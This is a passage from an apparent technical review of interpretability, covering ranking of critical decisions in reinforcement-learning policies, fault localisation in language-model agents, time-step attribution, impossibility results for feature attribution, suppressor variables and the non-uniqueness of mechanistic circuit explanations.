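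State B still scores 0.41 because, with these proportions of failures and default actions, any irrelevant state would score about that much. Only the order of Ochiai scores is informative. Tarantula, another of the four formulas, has a clearer neutral point. It compares how often the default action appears in failures with how often it appears in passes, and equals 0.5 when the two rates match. State A's Tarantula score is 0.81 and state B's is 0.51.

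The paper's printed definitions count the policy's action as the "executed" line. They give 0.24 for state A and 0.50 for state B, which ranks the irrelevant decision first. This ranking contradicts Pouget and colleagues' statement that a decision is less important where the default action is a good option, so the calculation above counts the default action as executed instead.

### Keeping only the top decisions

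Nobody knows the true importance of each decision in a large game, so Pouget and colleagues tested their rankings indirectly. They began with the default action in every state and restored the policy's own action in the highest-ranked states first. Then they measured how much they had to restore to recover 90 percent of the original performance, and compared the result with restoring states in random order. These are some of the results, including those for MiniGrid, in which the policy must find its way through a gap in a wall:

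| Task | States restored, ranked | States restored, random | Steps using the policy, ranked | Steps using the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

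In CartPole and Pong, the ranking clearly finds decisions that matter. In Demon Attack, restoring 20 percent of the states was enough, but the policy visits those states so often that it still chose 98 percent of the actions. That makes the result much less impressive than the 20 percent figure suggests. The method recovered 90 percent of performance in 17 of the 23 Atari games, but in 13 of those 17 the policy still chose at least 84 percent of the actions, so the simplified policies are hardly easier to understand than the originals.

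In the other six games, performance never recovered to 90 percent. Boxing reached only 30 percent, because 75 percent of the states the agent visited had not come up during the ranking, and Pouget and colleagues used the default action in all unranked states. Grouping states in a way suited to the particular game can help. When they described Breakout by the positions of the ball and paddle alone, the share of steps that needed the policy fell from 54 to 41 percent, although the share of states rose from 10 to 40 percent. The published figures also use the best of the four formulas at every point, so they somewhat overstate how well the method would work for a user who had to choose one formula in advance.

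The ranking also depends on the default action. If the default in CartPole were "move right", decisions would matter more when the pole leans left, since moving right would then make it fall. Pouget and colleagues could treat mirror-image states as one only because their default, repeating the previous action, favours neither side. When they repeated the experiments with a random action as the default, the results changed greatly for some tasks. The share of steps that needed the policy rose from 22 to 61 percent in CartPole and from 42 to 96 percent in Pong, and three games that had recovered 90 percent of performance no longer did. They nevertheless concluded that the choice of default made no difference to their findings.

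The conclusions from such a test can also depend on the comparison used. *Learning When to Think* (2026) studies policies that spend more internal computation on some decisions than on others. To test whether the extra computation matters, the researchers removed it from the quarter of decisions that used the most, then did the same for an equal number of random decisions and compared the resulting losses. The random decisions had less extra computation to remove, so a second comparison removes equal amounts from both groups. Changing a decision also changes which states the policy visits afterwards. To isolate the effect of the decision itself, the researchers can start from saved states and let the same policy finish every run.

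A ranking of important decisions can also miss the differences between two policies. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with one whose training they had stopped early, which earned less than half the reward. The two policies chose the same action in about 64 percent of all states and in 80 percent of those ranked in the top tenth, so most of their disagreements were in lower-ranked states.

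### Decisions that matter together

Importance can also be a difference in action values, where the value of an action is the total reward to expect after taking it. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, define the effect of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ as

$$C(s_t,a_t) = V(a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[V(a')\big]$$

Here $V(a)$ is the expected reward for the whole run if the policy takes action $a$ at step $t$ and makes its usual choices at every other step, and $a'$ is a random action. An effect of zero means a random action would do equally well on average. The closest equivalent for states A and B is the difference in pass rates, which is 0.55 for A and 0.01 for B. In twenty grid worlds where the agent had to avoid lava, this ranking recovered performance about as well as the fault-finding scores.

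However, changing one decision at a time can miss decisions that matter. Suppose a policy avoids a danger as long as it follows its own choice at either of two points. Changing either decision alone does no harm, so both have a measured effect of zero. The method of Pouget and colleagues can detect them because it switches several states in the same run. At a switching rate of 0.2, a fifth of the runs that switch the first point also switch the second and fail, while no run that leaves the first point alone fails for this reason. But with five such points, only about three runs in 10,000 would switch all five, so 1,000 runs would probably not reveal their effect.

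Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for groups of decisions for this reason. They collect runs in which most states use the default action, keep the successful ones, and note which states still followed the policy. They also collect runs in which most states follow the policy, keep the failures, and note which states used the default action. They then weight the states by the reward of each run and extract groups of states with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding quantities that vary together. Finally, they rank the groups by the reward the policy earns when it controls only the states in that group.

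The results were mixed. In the Atari game Krull, one version of the method beat both the single-state ranking and a ranking by how often the policy visits each state. In Bowling, all three versions needed fewer states than the single-state ranking, but more than the ranking by visits. Counted by steps, the best version reached 80 percent of the original reward before the ranking by visits did, but 95 percent after it. Levin and Chockler picked these two games as the best suited to their method, and report that in many others it beat only one of the two alternatives. They recommend trying several rankings.

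Another approach trains a second network to find the decisions that matter. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, build on an earlier method called StateMask, in which a mask network looks at each state and either leaves the policy's action in place or replaces it with a random one. StateMask trains the mask to keep the total reward as close as possible to the original. In the new version, the mask earns the task's reward plus a bonus $\alpha$ for every action it replaces:

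$$R' = R + \alpha\, m_t$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the mask replaces the action and 0 if it does not. Without the bonus, the mask could do well by never replacing anything. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, replacing an action is worthwhile when it costs 0.05 in expected reward but not when it costs 0.3. A state's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the action alone.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the masked policy cannot get more reward than the original if a random action is never better on average than the policy's own. They can therefore maximise reward directly, which simplifies training. In tests on simulated robots and on applications such as driving and network defence, the explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's and faster to produce. Restarting training from the states the explanations identified improved the policies more than restarting from random states.

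Unlike a table of counts, a mask network can score states it has never seen. But its scores may be arbitrary when decisions are redundant. In the example with two points of safety, the mask can get the highest reward by keeping the action at one point and replacing it at the other, and the reward doesn't determine which. One decision would then appear essential and the other irrelevant, although they are equally important.

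### Several meanings of "critical"

Researchers often call the states at the top of such rankings critical, but they define the word differently. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines a state as routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of total reward, and as critical otherwise. This definition suits studying training, when a policy learns by comparing the actions it tries. But if a finished policy always takes the same action in a given state, every state is routine, even one where any other action would be disastrous.

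*CARL* (2025) measured how much the reward varied when an agent that answers questions by searching and reading had its actions resampled in 294 states from 70 tasks. In more than half of the states, resampling had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10 percent, the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a reward between 0 and 1. The policy's choice of action was also less certain in the critical states, where the reward varied most.

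This link suggests a less demanding measure, which *DiVeR* (2026) uses for robots that act on images and instructions. *DiVeR* samples several possible actions from the policy and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the moment is critical. This doesn't require running the robot again, so the measure could also apply to recorded states. But disagreement doesn't always show how much a choice matters. A robot may be undecided between two equally good routes around a table, or certain of an action that causes it to drop a cup.

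*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states by how far an improved policy departs from the current one, which identifies the current policy's mistakes. If a policy always stops at a cliff edge, an improved policy would also stop there, so that state scores zero. The method of Pouget and colleagues would rank the same state near the top if the default action were to keep walking.

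States can also be important because of where they lie on the policy's usual paths. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states that the policy tends to move between, then pick out those that many paths pass through on the way to other groups. In a building with four rooms, these are the doorways. Their user study found that such states helped people understand a policy. But repeating the previous action may work perfectly well in a doorway, so the doorway could rank low by the effect of its decision.

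### Finding where an agent went wrong

Researchers have also used fault-finding scores to diagnose agents built on language models. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) lists the comparison of successful and failed runs as one of the main approaches. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), Ge, Xie and colleagues start with a failed run and repeat the task several times. A language model turns the logs into lists of actions and their results, and groups descriptions that mean the same thing. The researchers give high scores to actions that recur in failed runs and are rare in successful ones, and adjust the scores for how active each agent is.

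On 184 failures in which the decisive mistake was labelled, the method picked the right action in 29.35 percent of cases. The task is difficult. On the hand-built systems in the same collection, an earlier method that had a language model read the log found the right action 7.02 percent of the time, compared with 4.16 percent for random guessing.

Pouget and colleagues switch decisions at random, whereas this method relies on differences that happen to arise between runs, so it can fail to separate a mistake from its consequences. If an agent enters a poor search query and then opens a series of useless pages, both the query and the pages will be common in failed runs. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* that later steps may even show stronger signs of failure because they inherit the earlier mistake. Their method accounts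 for this and needs only recorded failures, with no labels for individual steps.

Intervening gives stronger evidence. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) contrasts rankings based on patterns with methods such as DoVer, which changes an intermediate state and checks whether the failure goes away. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking to guide repairs. Its system, SkillMorph, finds suspicious actions across repeated runs and several tasks, including errors from which the agent later recovered. It then traces each action to the written instructions the agent had consulted and rewrites those instructions.

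On a set of software tasks, the share that the agent solved at least once in three attempts was 15.84 percent higher than with the original instructions, and the share it solved in all three attempts was 30.03 percent higher. The diagnoses therefore seem useful, but these gains do not prove that each diagnosis was correct, because the rewriting may have improved the instructions in other ways.

### When a decision matters and which features produced it

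Suppose two CartPole networks choose the same action in every state, but one responds to the pole's angle and the other to its speed. Pouget and colleagues rank decisions using only actions and outcomes, so both networks would get the same ranking, apart from random variation between runs. The ranking shows that decisions matter most in states where the pole is close to falling, but it cannot show how either network detects those states.

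Some research connects decisions to features. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects features that separate states in which different actions are best. If two states have the same chosen features but some action is much more valuable in one than in the other, the features omit something important. This method identifies the features a good policy needs, but a trained network may rely on something else, such as a shortcut correlated with them. Ranking decisions can still narrow the search for what the network relies on. For example, a researcher could compute Jain and colleagues' percentages for vision, language and previous action only at the steps where the decision affects the outcome.

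The choice of outcome causes a further problem for networks trained on demonstrations. Suppose a network learns a person's habit of always searching the left-hand drawer first. If searching the right-hand drawer first would work equally well, a ranking based on success would place this decision near the bottom, even though the habit may be among the clearest signs of what the network learned from that person. A pass condition based on how closely a run matches the demonstration would give a different ranking.

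The larger obstacle is that the method requires rerunning the task. Nobody can rerun a depression interview with a different question to see how the same participant would have answered. A researcher could train a network to simulate participants, but the ranking would then depend on how accurate the simulation was. Pouget and colleagues worked with agents that had learned simulated tasks and games by trial and error, which are easy to restart and have a score that defines success. Their results are evidence that the method can find important decisions in some games, but they don't show whether it would work for networks trained on people's data.

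### Attribution over time steps

For a fixed recording, researchers can instead measure how the network's output depends on each event. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) calculates a Shapley value for each event by running the network with different sets of events present and replacing each absent event with an average one. The same procedure can score a feature across the whole sequence or at a single event.

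They applied it to a recurrent network, which reads events in order and carries a memory from one to the next. The network was trained to detect fraudsters who had taken over a customer's bank account. Its data consisted of about 20 million logins, transactions and changes to account settings. An explanation based only on the latest event would ignore whatever the network had stored in its memory.

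Half of the sequences had more than 138 events, far too many for exact Shapley values. Bento and colleagues therefore merge old events that have little influence. They divide the sequence into an older and a newer block and calculate a Shapley value for each, which takes only four runs of the network. Suppose the fraud score is 0.05 with neither block, 0.06 with the older block alone, 0.82 with the newer block alone and 0.84 with both. The older block's value is then

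$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.06-0.05)+(0.84-0.82)\big] = 0.015$$

The older block of events falls below the threshold of 0.025, so those events can share a single score. To merge as many events as possible, the method starts with the division just before the latest event and moves it back until the older block falls below the threshold. Merging reduced the median sequence length from 138.5 events to 14. It also made the estimates more stable, but they were still imprecise. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean.

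On average, the latest event accounted for 41 percent of the score and earlier events for the rest. In one sequence of 286 events, the network gave a fraud score of 0.84. A change to the account settings four events before the end received an attribution of 0.48, and the transaction just before the last received 0.24. The final transaction received 0.001. The network had apparently identified the account as stolen before the final transaction. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern of a settings change, a login and a transaction as typical of stolen accounts.

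The analysts' agreement makes the explanation plausible, but other results are better evidence of whether it is faithful. Two features scored zero in every sequence, and both turned out to be constant throughout the data. The customer's age scored high, and a later audit found that the network's false alarm rate differed for older customers. That fits with the network using age, although other features that vary with age could produce the same disparity.

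An average event, like an average voice, may not resemble any real one. Removing an event from a recording also leaves later events unchanged. Without the settings change, the record still contains the fraudster's login and transaction, although they might never have happened without it. The Shapley value of 0.48 therefore measures how the network responds to an altered record, not what would have happened if the bank had blocked the change.

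Later research extends the method to networks that make a prediction at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) applies it to networks that predict whether intensive-care patients will acquire resistant bacteria. The method explains each prediction using only the measurements up to that time, so a clinician can see which ones contributed to a warning when it appeared.

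Masks can also work on recordings. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to predict the final reward from a video of a task and another to give each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training favours weights that keep the prediction accurate, select few frames, and leave nothing useful for the prediction in the unselected frames. The method doesn't need a record of the actions, so it could in principle work on videos of people, but the tests used grid worlds and Atari games.

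Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot obtain the true reward for a masked video by running the task again, because the remaining frames do not form a continuous sequence. They therefore have to rely on the reward predictor for videos unlike those it was trained on. The method also selects the frames that best predict the outcome, which may not be the frames where a decision determined it. A frame of the agent standing beside the goal predicts success very well, even if the decision that mattered came much earlier.

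## What has been proved about attribution and about networks with many solutions

An attribution method returns scores for any network, whether or not those scores can answer the reader's question. Mathematical results show that scores cannot answer some questions, partly because many different networks can fit the same data and partly because a single network's scores leave out most of what the network does.

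### Many equally good networks

Suppose two microphones record the same voice, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the loudness at each. If the two readings are always equal, every network of the form

$$f = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

makes the same predictions, whatever the value of $w$. With $w = 1$ the gradient gives all the credit to the first microphone, and with $w = 0$ it gives all the credit to the second. The data cannot favour either network, so the result depends on accidents of training such as the random starting weights. Inputs recorded from people are rarely identical, but many are strongly correlated, and an overparameterised network has a great many such choices to make. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

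Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that correlated inputs limit what any ranking can achieve. They consider a training procedure that produces a different model $f$ for each random seed. An attribution method then gives each input $j$ one overall score for the model, $\varphi_j(f)$, such as the average size of its Shapley values. They define three properties that a ranking of the inputs might have:

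- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places input $j$ above input $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model the procedure can produce.
- A ranking is complete if it places one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only that, for any two inputs $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model scores $j$ higher and another, equally acceptable model scores $k$ higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it places $j$ above $k$ even for the model that scores $k$ higher, so it is not faithful to that model. The same argument applies if the ranking places $k$ above $j$.

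"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in most discussions of explanation. It means only that the ranking matches the scores, whether or not the scores describe the network accurately. The theorem therefore applies even to a perfect attribution method.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step. The files contain 305 theorems and lemmas. The central theorem assumes only that models disagree. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two inconsistencies in the assumptions behind their other results. Lean cannot check whether a particular dataset and training procedure produce models that disagree.

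Caraker and colleagues argue that when two inputs are interchangeable, like two equally good microphones, their ranking by importance will unavoidably differ between trained networks. Swapping the two inputs of any trained network gives another network that is just as accurate but has the opposite ranking. If training treats the inputs alike, each is equally likely to rank higher. But the argument requires the inputs to be interchangeable, not just correlated. If one microphone is much noisier than the other, nearly every trained network may rely more on the better one, and the ranking could be stable in practice.

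Their experiments show that instability is common but often less severe than random ordering would produce. They surveyed 77 public datasets using gradient-boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and found unstable rankings in 68 percent. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated pairs differed between models in 18.7 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from random ordering. They also derived formulas for how strongly a model favours one of two correlated inputs, but for neural networks they could say only that this depends on the architecture.

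Their solution, DASH, averages the scores of many models trained with different seeds. In the simulation, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. But in a breast cancer dataset, the order of two measures of size, perimeter and area, still reversed 29.8 percent of the time with 25 models, and stopped reversing only with 50. Training a network with billions of weights that many times would be very expensive.

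Averaging loses completeness because interchangeable inputs tie. Five such inputs have 120 possible orders, and the average does not show which one a given network follows. Caraker and colleagues reply that this information was unreliable anyway, since retraining would have produced another order. That is a good reply for someone studying what networks of this kind generally learn, but not for someone responsible for one network. If a clinic's network relies only on the first microphone and that microphone breaks, the network fails, even though the average split the credit equally. For debugging a network in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that network's own scores with a warning that they are unstable.

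Whenever models disagree in this way, the theorem rules out a full ranking that is true of all of them. An accurate ranking for one network is still possible, as are coarser statements about all the networks, such as that each depends on loudness from one microphone or the other.

### Equal scores and opposite behaviour

A network's scores are not easy to interpret even when the question is only about that network. The two voice-and-words networks had the same Shapley values but behaved differently when the sound failed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result of this kind for complete and linear attribution methods.

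"Complete" here has nothing to do with ties. A method is complete if its scores for an example $x$ add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

Here the baseline $X$ can be a single input or all the training data. A method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were explained alone. SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, is complete and linear. So is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the example and multiplies it by the distance travelled. The plain gradient is not complete.

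A network with one input shows the problem. Let $x$ be a participant's speech rate, rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and this participant is at 1. With only one input, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Consider three networks made of straight-line pieces:

| Network | Rule | Score at $x = 1$ | Effect of slightly faster speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| B | $2x$ up to 0.75, then $3 - 2x$ | 1 | Output falls |
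| C | $1 - x$ up to 0.5, then $x$ | 0 | Output rises |

Networks A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways to faster speech. Networks A and C behave identically at rates above 0.5, but C's score is zero. Reading zero as "no effect" would therefore be wrong for C, and reading a positive score as "more of this raises the output" would be wrong for B. The score depends on what the network does at the baseline, which may be far from the participant's data.

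Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's task as a test between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's lowest success rates over all networks with one behaviour and over all networks with the other. For any test based only on the scores of a complete and linear method, they proved that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than random guessing.

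The theorem covers any question about how the output depends on an input near the example, and Bilodeau and colleagues work through several. One is whether the output is sensitive to a small change. Another, called recourse, is whether a person should raise or lower an input, such as a credit score, to get a better decision. A related task is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether a diagnosis from an X-ray depends on the pixels of a watermark. They also criticise a study of who may join cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall survival result. By the theorem, a value near zero alone does not justify that conclusion.

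The result assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the question is about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with a variety of simple behaviours further away. Networks of a reasonable size can do this, but linear models cannot, and for linear models these scores do recover the true behaviour.

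This worst-case theorem shows that for every pair of behaviours there are networks that cannot be told apart by their scores, but it does not show that training on interviews or brain scans would produce such networks. Someone who knew enough about the data or the training procedure to rule them out might learn something from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. They proved that for models of the form $f = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of change at $x = 1$ between 25 and 50 percent of the time for a range of baselines. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline averages 0 and its square averages 0.6, the gradient is $2a - 1$ and the score is $(a - 1) - 0.6a = 0.4a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 percent of the time.

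They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and measured how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these changes little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are less worrying than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually want to know about regions such as the mouth or eyes. But the results on tables show that SHAP and integrated gradients can also fail on networks that were not specially constructed.

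Their remedy is to state the task exactly and then run the network on inputs chosen for that task. To learn whether slower speech would lower the output, one can slow the speech and run the network again. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the question is whether changing ten features by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. They calculate that about 20,000 runs at randomly chosen values would detect such sensitivity over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, five runs would be enough for a single feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could check every number in a sound recording this way.

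A well-chosen question can take far less work to answer. Tang and colleagues swapped audio between participants to test directly whether a different voice would change the network's decision. They needed no attribution scores, but the answer holds only for the kind of change they made.

### An input that cancels noise

Even when a score correctly describes how a network responds, a reader may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The clearest case is the suppressor variable. Suppose a network has to tell from EEG which of two states a participant is in. The brain signal $s$ is +1 in one state and −1 in the other. A brain electrode records this signal plus a disturbance $d$ from blinking, and an eye electrode records only the disturbance:

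$$x_{\text{brain}} = s + d, \qquad x_{\text{eye}} = d$$

Let $d$ be 2 during a blink and 0 otherwise, with blinks in half of the recordings in each state. A classifier that uses only the eye electrode can't do better than chance, and one that uses only the brain electrode can reach 75 percent accuracy, because a reading of 1 could come from either state. Subtracting the eye reading from the brain reading recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier is $x_{\text{brain}} - x_{\text{eye}}$, which is 100 percent accurate.

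This classifier's weights are 1 and −1, which suggests that both channels contribute equally, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes for the same two-channel problem. If the eye electrode picked up blinks at only half strength, its best weight would be −2, and it would look twice as important as the electrode that records the brain.

Shapley values also give credit to the eye electrode, but how much depends on what replaces an absent reading. The interventional version uses readings from random recordings, ignoring what the other electrode shows. The conditional version uses only readings that occur together with the known one. Each cell in the last two columns gives the brain electrode's score and then the eye electrode's:

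| State | Blink | Brain reading | Eye reading | Output | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | No | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0, +1 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| +1 | Yes | 3 | 2 | +1 | +2, −1 | +1, 0 |
| −1 | No | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2, +1 | −1, 0 |
| −1 | Yes | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

In the bottom row, the brain electrode reads 1, which is its average and fits either state. The eye electrode shows a blink, which added 2 to the brain electrode's reading, so the brain signal itself must have been −1. The interventional version attributes the prediction entirely to the eye electrode, and the conditional version attributes half of it to that electrode, even though the eye reading is unrelated to the participant's state.

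Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores of many methods for a similar problem with continuous noise. When the noise in the two inputs is correlated, the gradient, integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value credit the suppressor. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the example, does too. Removing or shuffling the suppressor makes the classifier worse, so an explanation that ranks it highly would pass an ablation test.

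Some methods gave the suppressor a score of zero. One is the activation pattern, which measures how each input varies with the network's output across the data. In the EEG example the output equals $s$, so its covariance is 1 with the brain reading and 0 with the eye reading. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues recommended converting a linear model's weights into activation patterns for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Researchers still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to a linear decoder trained on magnetic recordings of the brain, because the decoder can give weight to places with no relevant signal.

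### Whether credit to a suppressor is a mistake

Haufe and colleagues consider an explanation false if it gives credit to a suppressor. They propose that an input should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label, and argue that nearly every practical use of attribution assumes this. A high score for the eye electrode would mislead a scientist looking for signs of a disease. It might also lead a doctor who knows that blinks are irrelevant to distrust a model that is working correctly, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns.

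The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. If a hiring network gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be penalising one sex or removing a difference between the sexes that distorts another input, and an attribution score cannot show which. Haufe and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good network would use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so the attribution method would credit age although age alone does not predict the disease.

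But the network does use the eye electrode. If the electrode came loose and always read zero, the network's accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 percent, and an engineer would want an explanation to show that dependence. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice between the two aims depends on what the explanation is for. They suggest that an explanation of a lending model should be true to the model, while one meant to lead to biological discoveries should be true to the data.

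Researchers disagree in a similar way about the two kinds of Shapley value. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Choosing between them does not settle the argument about suppressors, since both give the eye electrode credit in the EEG example.

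Much of the dispute is about what it means for an input to change. When the participant blinks, both readings rise by 2 and the output stays the same. When a technician raises only the eye reading by 2, the output falls by 2. Haufe and colleagues are considering the blink when they question whether the network "uses" a suppressor, since its output is unrelated to the eye reading across real recordings. Their critics are considering the technician's change. Both descriptions are correct, so a score for the eye electrode is true of the network's wiring but false as a claim about what predicts the participant's state. Haufe and colleagues are right that readers often want to know what predicts the state, and a score alone doesn't show that it describes the wiring instead.

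Their proposed rule has trouble when the label depends on a combination of inputs, as in some of Wenderoth and colleagues' artificial data. Each input may then be unrelated to the label when taken alone, so under the rule any credit to it would be a mistake, even though the inputs together determine the label. Martin and Haufe (*cc-Shapley*, 2026) accept that looking at one input at a time is not enough, and try to use knowledge of what causes what to separate real combinations from suppression.

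Their example is a blood test for diabetes taken after breakfast. Glucose starts at 85, rises by 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, and is 40 higher in people with diabetes, with some random noise added. A reading of 125 is normal for someone without diabetes who ate 100 grams, but suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing. Ordinary Shapley values therefore treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader could take to mean that eating more protects against the disease.

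Martin and Haufe's version scores breakfast by what it would reveal about diabetes if someone had set the glucose value by hand instead of observing it. A value set by hand doesn't depend on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. The eye electrode would score zero for the same reason. But the method needs a causal diagram of how the data arose, which is easy to draw for blinks and much harder for the pauses, pitch, medication and mood in an interview.

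The suppressor result is a counterexample, so it does not prove that attribution always misleads. In one respect it is harder to dismiss than the networks in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which training might never produce. Successful training does produce the suppressor problem, because the best possible classifier has to subtract the eye reading. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes the extent of the problem in practice as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Wilming and colleagues studied only two inputs and a linear classifier, and they expect real suppressors to carry at least some information about the label. Blinking, for example, may change with a participant's state.

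### Many circuits in one network

Input scores leave out how a network uses each input. To study this, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm that the network's internal parts carry out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards lead to a single explanation. They counted the explanations of one fixed network, whereas Caraker and colleagues compare many trained networks.

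Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. An explanation has to state which algorithm the network follows and which neurons carry out each step. The network was small enough for a computer to search through the candidate explanations.

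One common strategy begins by finding a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that gives the right answers even when the rest of the network is removed. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", that matched the neuron's activity. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, about 45,500 in all.

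The other strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its steps. To test a match causally, the researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would have been for a different input, makes the corresponding change to the neurons, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. Someone who had tried just one of the algorithms could reasonably have concluded that it was the network's real method.

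These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because circuits did not have to be as small as possible, and some of the 85 may differ only in parts that have little effect. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation still did not identify a single one.

They repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one matching of an algorithm to neurons. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. This fits the idea that overparameterisation is part of the cause, although many explanations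 remained.

These results are counts for specific networks, not a proof about networks in general. Most of the counts are partial, because the number of candidates grows too fast to check them all. They show that passing these tests does not guarantee a unique explanation, but not that every network has many. For a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

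Whether an explanation has to be unique is also debatable. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. On the view that uniqueness is unnecessary, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Those who want more could require it to account for all of the network's activity and to give evidence that the parts it leaves out do not matter.

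The practical view is easier to defend for XOR than for a network trained on people. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so a researcher can check that different explanations agree on all of them. No collection of interviews comes close to covering everything people might say. Two explanations of a depression network could agree on every recorded participant and still predict different outputs for the next person.

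## Tests in which the right answer is planted in advance

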